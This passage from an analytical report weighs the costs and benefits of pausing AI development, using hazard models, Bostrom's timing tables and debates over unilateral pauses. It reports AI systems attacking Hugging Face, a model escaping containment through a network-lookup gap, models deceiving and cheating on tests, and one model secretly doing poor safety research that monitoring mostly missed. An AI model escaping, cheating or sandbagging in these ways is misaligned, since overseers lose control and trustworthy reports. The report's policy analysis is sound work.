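In two further versions, danger continues after takeoff. In the first, this later danger makes up a quarter of the cumulative hazard at full speed, and a 12-month pause lowers the total risk by 54 points. In the second, the final model remains as dangerous as it was when takeoff ended until further research makes it safer, and the same pause lowers the total risk by 56 points. Both reductions are almost the same as before.

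However, both versions assume that capabilities stop rising and that the remaining danger shrinks as research continues. Neither includes a further jump to superintelligence. The model's final AI is better than the top human experts, but the step view is mainly about systems far beyond that level.

Gan's picture of danger fits the earlier systems well but a superintelligence less well. People can monitor an AI of roughly human ability, and some of its attempts to escape will fail, so better safeguards plausibly reduce the hazard bit by bit. But a superintelligence that wanted to take control and could do so whenever it chose would not need many chances, and halving the number of its flaws might not halve the danger. A person could accept that danger falls gradually with better safeguards during takeoff and still expect a superintelligence to remain dangerous until alignment is solved. For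 that person, a short pause during takeoff would make it more likely that humans are still in control when they face that problem, with AIs they can trust to help them solve it.

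## What a month of delay achieves, depending on when it comes and how it is used

In Gan's model, the value of a month of delay is roughly how much researchers learn in that month, multiplied by the share that still applies to the AIs that eventually become dangerous and by the danger still ahead. All three change over time, so two pauses of the same length can have very different values.

Suppose a month of safety research on 2023 models taught researchers a fifth as much as a month on today's models, and half of what they learned is now obsolete. If the danger ahead was the same in both years, a one-month pause today is worth as much as a ten-month pause in 2023.

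### What a pause in 2023 would have taught

Amodei's question about pausing was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He considers the models of 2023 too weak to have taught researchers much.

Nora Belrose, one of the debaters in *Pause For Thought*, made a similar argument at the time. Alignment researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing how it fails and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models. Belrose thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have had few interesting failures to correct.

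Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and spread misleading ideas that the field later had to unlearn. One example of this work was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. Daniel Filan, who also took part in the debate, defended the book. He thought parts of it were correct, and that one approach it discussed resembles what alignment researchers went on to do. Alexander thinks that some of the theory was useful, but that most of the book's guesses about practical research now seem outdated.

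The years before 2020 are not a very close match for a pause in 2023, because only a few people worked on alignment then and they had no GPT-4. But later events partly support Belrose. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a large group of AI agents would behave while hacking another company, because GPT-4 was not capable of such an attack.

A six-month pause in 2023 might also have postponed every later model by up to six months. Researchers would have spent all the extra months studying GPT-4, and would have had no more time with the later models.

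The timing of a pause matters less to people who hope theory will solve alignment. Wentworth thinks theorists can learn almost as much from other goal-directed systems as from advanced AI, so in his view an early pause would be almost as useful as a later one.

Belrose's objection also applies to a long pause that starts now, since researchers might eventually run out of things to learn from the best model they have. A slowdown avoids the problem by giving them new models from time to time. Supporters of a pause can reply that if research stalls, governments can end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly.

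### Choosing the moment

Alexander distinguishes a "simple pause", which starts now and lasts a fixed time, from a "surgical pause", which starts right before developers would build dangerous AI. Researchers would use the surgical pause to work on the most advanced models that are still safe to study. Its length would depend on how far Western companies were ahead of China. If they were two years ahead, they would pause for just under two years.

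A surgical pause requires people to know when dangerous AI is about to arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time from six months before their best guess to six months after. If they plan to pause three months before the guessed date, there is a 25% chance they will be too late. To be sure of pausing in time, they have to start six months before it, and may then be as much as a year early.

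Amodei's own forecast suggests that the useful period could be short. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If he was right, models became worth studying only a year or so before they could do enormous damage.

Gan's results suggest that pausing too early is a smaller mistake than pausing too late. Waiting for the best moment gained at most a few percentage points, while a pause near the end of takeoff could make catastrophe more likely. These results cover only pauses during takeoff, when the first model is already advanced, so they don't show that a pause in 2023 would have been nearly as good as one now.

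### What people do with the time

A co-author of Plan A argued in August 2026 that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect guide to how much it reduces risk. The co-author thinks it matters more how much relevant safety work gets done and how large a safety tax developers can bear.

Safety work is relevant if it concerns the kind of AI that will eventually be dangerous. The author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned from it.

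How much work gets done also depends on how much AIs can contribute. The author thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes might take hundreds or even thousands of years of progress at human speed. Unlike Plan A, a slowdown that stops AI at a low level of capability would leave humans to do nearly all of this work themselves.

The author gives these chances of a great future:

| What happens | Chance of a great future |
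|---|---|
| No slowdown | 20% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown | 50% |
| A well-run ten-year slowdown | 95% |

In the crude slowdown, governments impose harsh limits on computing power and make no exception for safety research, because they can't tell it apart from capabilities research. The well-run slowdown follows the path that Plan A describes. The crude slowdown gains 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and the well-run one gains another 45 on top of that.

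The author also thinks that five well-run years could reduce the risk of AI takeover far more than ten crude ones. The table is consistent with this if each well-run year removes the same share of the remaining risk. Ten well-run years cut the chance of missing a great future from 80% to 5%, a factor of 16, so five would cut it by a factor of four, to 20%. Ten crude years leave it at 50%, a reduction that would take about 20 well-run months at the same rate.

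That is encouraging for short pauses, but the early years of Plan A might achieve less than the later ones. Much of the plan's benefit comes from AIs doing alignment research after people have learned to trust them, which takes years. If the plan stopped after 20 months, researchers might still be building the containment.

The 95% is also generous, because it assumes that people carry out each step well and it comes from someone who helped write the plan. The gap between 50% and 95% mostly reflects how much that author thinks good management matters. Kokotajlo, another author, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the plan.

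Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, believes that good management could speed up safety research more than tenfold. If so, researchers could learn as much in a well-managed pause of six months as in a badly managed one of five years.

Computing power alone probably can't produce a tenfold improvement. In Gan's model, a company that raises the share of computing power it gives to safety from 5% to 55% learns only about twice as fast. The rest would have to come from things like choosing better questions, getting more out of AI researchers, and giving outside experts access to the models.

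### Better use without more delay

A company can get some of the benefit of a pause without any delay by moving computing power from customers to safety research. In Gan's model, this cuts the risk from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%.

Gan also tested policies that take computing power from capabilities research, which delays more capable AI. With the same limit on customers' total losses, the best of these policies reduced the risk by at most one more percentage point. Delay also deprives customers of better models, so a tight limit on their losses leaves little room for it. The small reduction therefore doesn't mean that delay is useless.

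Larsen and Dean want companies to change how fast they develop AI and how they use their computing power. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 64% to 19%. Much of the difference goes to serving customers, but the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Independent auditors would verify the figures. Simply halting training could free as much computing power, but it wouldn't ensure that any of it went to safety.

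### How delay pays a safety tax

In Kokotajlo's example, a company's computing power doubles every year, so it needs a delay of more than two years before it can use a safer method that takes five times as much computing power. A one-year delay is enough for a method that takes twice as much, and six months is enough for one that takes about 1.4 times as much.

Monitoring costs even less. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Even if all the company's costs rose 20%, about three months of growth would cover the increase.

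Companies also have to be willing to give up the less safe method, and a company that does so alone falls behind its rivals. When a pause applies to all of them, governments can ban that method, so no company falls behind by giving it up. Even then, the benefit lasts only as long as companies keep using the safer method after the pause.

### A rule's length is different from the delay it causes

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive. A rule can remain in force for years and barely change when those AIs arrive, or it can delay them by much longer than the period it specifies.

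For example, Amodei has proposed requiring a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models. The rule directly targets recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

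The delay is limited because the company continues its research during the wait with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But the rule applies again to each new model, so the small losses add up to more than 60 days.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a company develops four models in a row, each taking eight units of work. The company starts at one unit per month. Each new model doubles the company's speed, but only after a two-month wait.

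| Model | Development time without waits | Development time with waits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 4 months | 5 months |
| Third | 2 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 15 months | 18 months |

To build the second model, the company works at the old speed for two months and finishes two units, then finishes the other six in three months with the help of the first model. The two-month wait delays the second model by only one month, because the company still works at half speed during the wait. Three waits therefore cause a three-month delay.

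If the old speed is *v* and the new speed is *u*, a wait of *W* days costs

*W*(1 − *v*/*u*)

provided that the next model takes at least that long to build. If a new model makes research only 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days. Twelve such waits, one after another, would cost 120 days.

The rule has more effect when models improve quickly. If a company produces a better model every month, a 60-day lag forces it to do research with a model two versions old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) therefore expect such rules to help mainly in the long term. They also discuss a freeze, which bans companies from using any model above a certain capability to do AI research. Ideally, they would combine a lag or freeze with a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, because the cap slows development immediately.

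### How the estimates differ

Lifland has published estimates for waiting periods and for a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. The table compares them with Gould and Bostock's figures and the one-year estimate for a cap on computing power.

| Policy | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
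| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
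| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | The rapid part of AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates for waiting periods differ partly because they are for different milestones. The delay grows during takeoff, so it is longest for superintelligence, which comes last. Lifland's estimates are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. He also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

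The two sets of figures roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. That modelling can change a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an update that moved the predicted date for full automation of coding about three to five years later.

The six-week delay achieves so little because only one training run has to wait. Researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run starts. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but six weeks of this kind of delay still appear to be worth much less than a 14-day wait that companies apply throughout takeoff.

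If the 126 days came as a pause at the start of takeoff, Gan's equation implies that risk would fall by about 13 percentage points, from 75% to 62%. The 37 days would lower it by about four points. The true reductions could be smaller, because waiting periods spread the delay across takeoff, and in Gan's model a later month of delay usually reduces risk less.

A waiting period gives researchers time to test each new model before it can influence the next one. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that for a set number of days, companies use a new model only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. Some faults take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many AIs work together, during long tasks, or in models with memory.

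Wang would let companies continue training during the wait, accepting less delay in exchange for better testing. If companies had to stop, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Their methods would also keep improving during the stop, and they could catch up quickly afterwards.

### What OpenAI's pauses produced

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show what a company can achieve in a couple of weeks. The first came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, though the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards. But Fortune reports that other research and product work continued, so the effective delay may have been much shorter than two weeks.

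OpenAI mostly used the time to repair the faults the attack had exposed. It separated risky work from the internet more strictly and tried to break into its own research systems to find weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to its more capable models. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so that work could resume before much of the other research.

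The company was also learning about Astra, a new model it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that more tests had confirmed the suspicion. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, another model escaped from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model found a gap in the system that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. The company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

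During that stop, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

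Short pauses can evidently produce useful repairs. The engineers knew what had gone wrong and could test whether they had fixed it. But the first round of repairs did not prevent the second escape, which exposed a weakness the engineers had missed. This fits the gradual view of containment, in which each repair removes only some of the danger. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's models had become better aligned, since a model that can't reach the internet might still do so if it could.

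### A delayed model and a low cheating rate

OpenAI also delayed a release because of alignment problems. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

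In December, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the models tested. The delay may have contributed, since OpenAI probably used some of the time to correct faults that its tests had found. The model also remained competitive, matching Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, on one broad index of capability (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). But Mowshowitz judges in *AI #197* (2026) that it had become less useful in many ways despite its intelligence.

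However, we can't tell from these figures how much the extra weeks helped. We would need GPT-6.1 Astra's cheating rate in the same scenarios, and preferably the rate for a version that OpenAI had improved without any delay. OpenAI also changed its monitoring, training and standards during the same months, and any of these might explain the low rate. The cheating rates of the two Google models in the table differ by almost 55 percentage points, so rates can vary widely even within one company.

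The tests also measure only the cheating that Gray Swan could detect. There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to cheat only when nobody could tell, but a model that had would also get a low score.

### A fault that monitoring mostly missed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed it. This is closer to the hidden faults that supporters of the step view fear.

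The fault is also hard for the new safeguards to catch. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model can quietly do a poor job without doing any of these things. Cutting off internet access doesn't help either, since the model can do bad research inside its test environment.

OpenAI did eventually discover the problem, which counts against the idea that people notice such faults almost immediately or never. Wentworth could reply that we can't learn about the faults people will never find from the ones they do. Both points are fair, and a single case can't settle how many faults are eventually found and how many never are.

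The discovery also affects how much a pause is worth, because most plans for using one well rely on AIs to do much of the research. If those AIs covertly do half as much useful safety work as they appear to, a 12-month pause that depends on them produces about six months of progress. The bigger danger is that nobody notices the shortfall and governments end the pause on schedule, believing that the half-done research is finished.

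## Benefits and costs of a short pause when alignment remains unsolved

A pause has some value even if researchers learn nothing about alignment while it lasts. If superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, building it a year later would give about eight billion people one more year of life each, apart from the few who die of something else first.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years. One more year is therefore a fortieth of the time they would lose if extinction happened now. Someone who counts only those years should value a one-year postponement of certain extinction as much as a cut of 2.5 percentage points in the risk of extinction now. If the chance of catastrophe is only 30%, the postponement is worth 30% as much, or 0.75 percentage points.

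The person-years of life gained from a pause depend on the effective delay rather than the pause's formal length. Gould and Bostock expect a 14-day waiting period to produce a 37-day delay, which would add about 0.8 billion person-years if catastrophe is certain.

### Learning whether to wait longer

A short pause can also show whether a longer one is necessary. Suppose a government thinks alignment is equally likely to be nearly solved, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or far from solved, with a 60% risk. A long pause would cut the 60% to 10%, but the government won't agree to one without evidence that it's needed. If it goes ahead now, the overall risk is 31%. If a short pause reveals which case is true, and the government then takes a long pause only if alignment is far from solved, the overall risk is 6%.

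The information is worth nothing if the government would go ahead whatever it learned. If the government would have chosen the long pause without the information, having it can save years of waiting but doesn't make anyone safer.

Tests can also give false reassurance. If they miss the dangerous case 30% of the time, the risk in this example is 13.5% instead of 6%. That is still much better than 31%, but worse than taking the long pause without testing. The worry is realistic, since OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed a model that was secretly doing poor safety work.

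*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models such tests. Developers have a system whose risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They test it each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and a system with a risk of *r* fails with probability *r*. The test reliably distinguishes a 5% risk from a 95% one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. If 10% and 20% are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that the risk is 10% only from 50% to about 53%.

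Bostrom compares the best policy with and without tests in eight scenarios. Testing lengthens the average wait before launch in four of them and shortens it in the other four. In one scenario, the wait grows from 1.5 years to 3 and the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the wait shrinks from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both as improvements, the second because it saves about two years of waiting for little extra risk. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge let the results change their decision.

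### Bostrom's case against waiting long

Bostrom's main concern is the harm caused by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient might die first.

He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then gives people more expected years than never launching it if

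(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay when safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year:

| Share of remaining risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
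|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longer when the starting risk is higher, and longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, a short pause removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that it is better not to delay at all, even at a starting risk of 80%.

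A rough rule explains the table. With a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, 2.5% of people die each year. If the current risk is *p*, early superintelligence would save them with probability 1 − *p*, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 × (1 − *p*) percentage points. At a 50% risk, the threshold is 1.25 points. Reducing the risk by 1% of its current level over the next year removes only half a point, so launching at once is better in Bostrom's model. A 10% reduction removes five points, which makes waiting worthwhile.

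The best delay depends on what people value. With a 20% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, it is 8.1 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. Adding a modest aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 1.1 years.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have the system to study. Developers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next twelve. After that, progress is much slower. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after it arrives lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pause briefly.

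This is one of the few models in which a short pause is better than either a long pause or none. But many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. If researchers kept learning quickly for five years, the same reasoning would favour a longer pause.

### A break-even for one year

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 60 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. On a simple count of present lives, a one-year pause would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of the delay.

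The actual break-even is a little lower, because superintelligence saves nobody if it goes wrong. It is about 0.5 percentage points if the risk of extinction is 30%, and about 0.2 if the risk is 75%.

In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, far above the break-even. Someone who is 99% confident that alignment needs at least ten years would expect the pause to add only 0.15 points to the chance of success. Even they can accept the pause on this count, because they think superintelligence built on schedule would almost certainly kill the 60 million along with everyone else.

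The current death rate of 0.75% is less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's model. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short pause, because most people are still young or middle-aged. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, realistic death rates lengthen the best delay from about eight months to roughly eight years, even after accounting for the ageing of people now alive.

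### What the count leaves out

The largest omission is people who don't exist yet. Extinction would prevent all future generations, while a one-year pause would only delay them. Counting just ten future people for each person alive today lowers the break-even from 0.75 points to about 0.07. Bostrom acknowledges setting this perspective aside and says his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Many living people would also object to gambling with their children's lives or humanity's survival, even if the gamble raised their own life expectancy.

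The count is also based on optimistic assumptions about how much superintelligence would achieve and how soon. New treatments take time to test and distribute. If they gave each of the 60 million people only ten more years, a one-year pause would mean losing 600 million person-years, compared with about 320 billion for extinction. The pause would then break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points.

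Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before launch.

Some omitted considerations favour launching sooner. Superintelligence might relieve enormous suffering as well as prevent deaths, and it might protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A pause also affects people unequally, since a 25-year-old can probably live through a five-year wait for a safer launch but a terminally ill person can't. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the optimal delay further.

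Loss of control doesn't always mean extinction. If misaligned AI left people alive in permanent servitude, a count of deaths would measure none of the harm.

### How a pause could make later safety harder

A pause can also use up political will that will be needed for safety later. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it matters. If calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who made them could also lose credibility. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute hoped instead that a short pause would build support for longer work. A pause with a specific task and a published result seems more likely to build that support than one that simply expires.

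Computing power also builds up during a pause, which could make progress dangerously fast afterward. Bostrom adds that people would have had less experience living with intermediate AI systems.

A developer that pauses alone also spends its lead. The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead to afford safety at all, because monitoring and delays are expensive. If the leaders paused now, he expects the companies behind them to catch up, and all of them to take more risks afterwards. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.)

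### How long a lone leader can wait

A leader that pauses can stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the follower's own monthly progress, and *δ* the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

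ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, so it needs 12 months to overtake. Both the six months and the 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan derived the 81% from them. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months for a Chinese company lies between the two.

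Gan then compares the risk of catastrophe from both countries' AI. The risk is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. In this model, a one-year pause therefore reduces the risk almost as much without the rival's cooperation as with it. An agreement helps by extending the pause beyond the first year, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

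Those results depend heavily on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, for instance because it uses its AI to stop the other country's programme. If the other country still completes its own takeoff, with its weaker safety research, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. In that case, a pause protects people only if it also changes what the other country does afterwards.

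A pause agreement gets harder to keep as time passes. Both sides continue to collect chips, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The other side has less time to notice and respond, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating.

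In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling that cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain and lose, so they are useful mainly for showing what would make a pause last longer.

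A leader that loses its lead during a pause may still regain it. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and the leader still completes takeoff first after it restarts. The harm from being overtaken therefore depends on what the follower could do with a temporary advantage.

National rules short of a pause can backfire too. Gan finds that a monthly cap on risk, or a waiting period before companies use new models for research, lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the total danger if the follower is racing. Both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end of takeoff, when a follower that catches up would have very capable AI.

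### Whether to stop alone

In autumn 2026, many people in the AI safety community argued about whether a company should stop even if its rivals won't. Scott Alexander criticised the idea in his essay *Against SURA*. He uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to mean the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop regardless of what others do, and that employees should quit, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

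Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. As the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies race to build the largest lead they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

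Plan C therefore depends on a short pause. Alexander objects to pausing now because it would use up the lead that makes a later pause possible, and he expects a later pause to do more good.

This works only if there is a lead to use. Anthropic seems to be following a similar plan, and in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects it to end up less than a month ahead. Buterin's objection is mainly moral. He thinks that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that a plan in which the good side accelerates to win fails this test because every side can believe it is the good one. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help even there.

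In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It defines the pause by its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

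The condition limits how much of its lead a company can lose. Suppose a trial pause uses up two months of that lead and has some chance of bringing about a joint pause that delays dangerous AI by twelve months. If every month of delay is worth the same, the trial is worthwhile when that chance is above one in six. If a month of lead is worth twice as much when saved for later, as Alexander's plan assumes, the chance has to be above one in three. Counting what researchers learn during the two months would lower both thresholds.

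Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to stop if the others do than to actually stop, even though such a promise is meant to preserve a company's lead. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to "work out a pause among themselves", though he accepts that they might fail. The two sides still disagree about whether one company should pause first. The answer depends on how likely the others are to follow.

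### Whether development would restart

Some critics think a short pause would turn into a very long one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress comes only from better chips and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave and progress would slow to the pace of chip improvements. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

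In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

A pause also doesn't have to stop companies from selling AI. A character in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, points out that China and the United States could slow the training of new models and keep running the ones people already use. Companies would still have customers, although investors who had paid for rapid growth might be disappointed. OpenAI released a new flagship model after its two pauses in 2026, so short pauses at one company evidently don't cause a collapse, but they are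 much weaker evidence about a two-year halt across the industry.

If an investment collapse stretched a two-year pause into a ten-year delay, many more people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, but alignment researchers could get the decade that pessimists say they need. They might have less money for research during that time, however, because AI companies employ many of them and supply the models they study.

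## How beliefs about alignment difficulty decide the matter

Whether a two-year pause that stretched into ten would be a setback or a rescue depends largely on how hard alignment is. But people can mean at least three things when they call alignment hard:

1. Catastrophe is likely without a pause.
2. Research reduces the risk slowly.
3. Testing can't reveal the flaws that matter most.

These beliefs often go together, but they don't have to. One person might put the risk at 75% only because companies are rushing, and expect a year of careful work to remove most of it. Another might put it at 75% because alignment needs a theory that will take decades to develop. A one-year pause is worth far more to the first person.

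Carlsmith distinguishes between safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A pause is a form of capability restraint, and how much it helps depends on how much safety progress people make while it lasts. They also need good risk evaluation to know when to end it.

### What one more year is worth

Estimates of the starting risk vary widely. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 75%, but notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

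The table shows the results of Gan's equation for three starting risks. At the fitted speed, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The table leaves out the danger of running existing AIs during the pause.

| Risk without a pause | Speed of research | Risk after a 1-year pause | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fitted | 4% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | Fitted | 39% | 16% | Under 0.1% |
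| 99.9% | Fitted | 91% | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | A tenth of fitted | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| 75% | A tenth of fitted | 71% | 68% | 39% |
| 99.9% | A tenth of fitted | 99.8% | 99.6% | 91% |
| 75% | Fitted, but nine tenths of the hazard comes from flaws research can't find | 73% | 72% | 71% |

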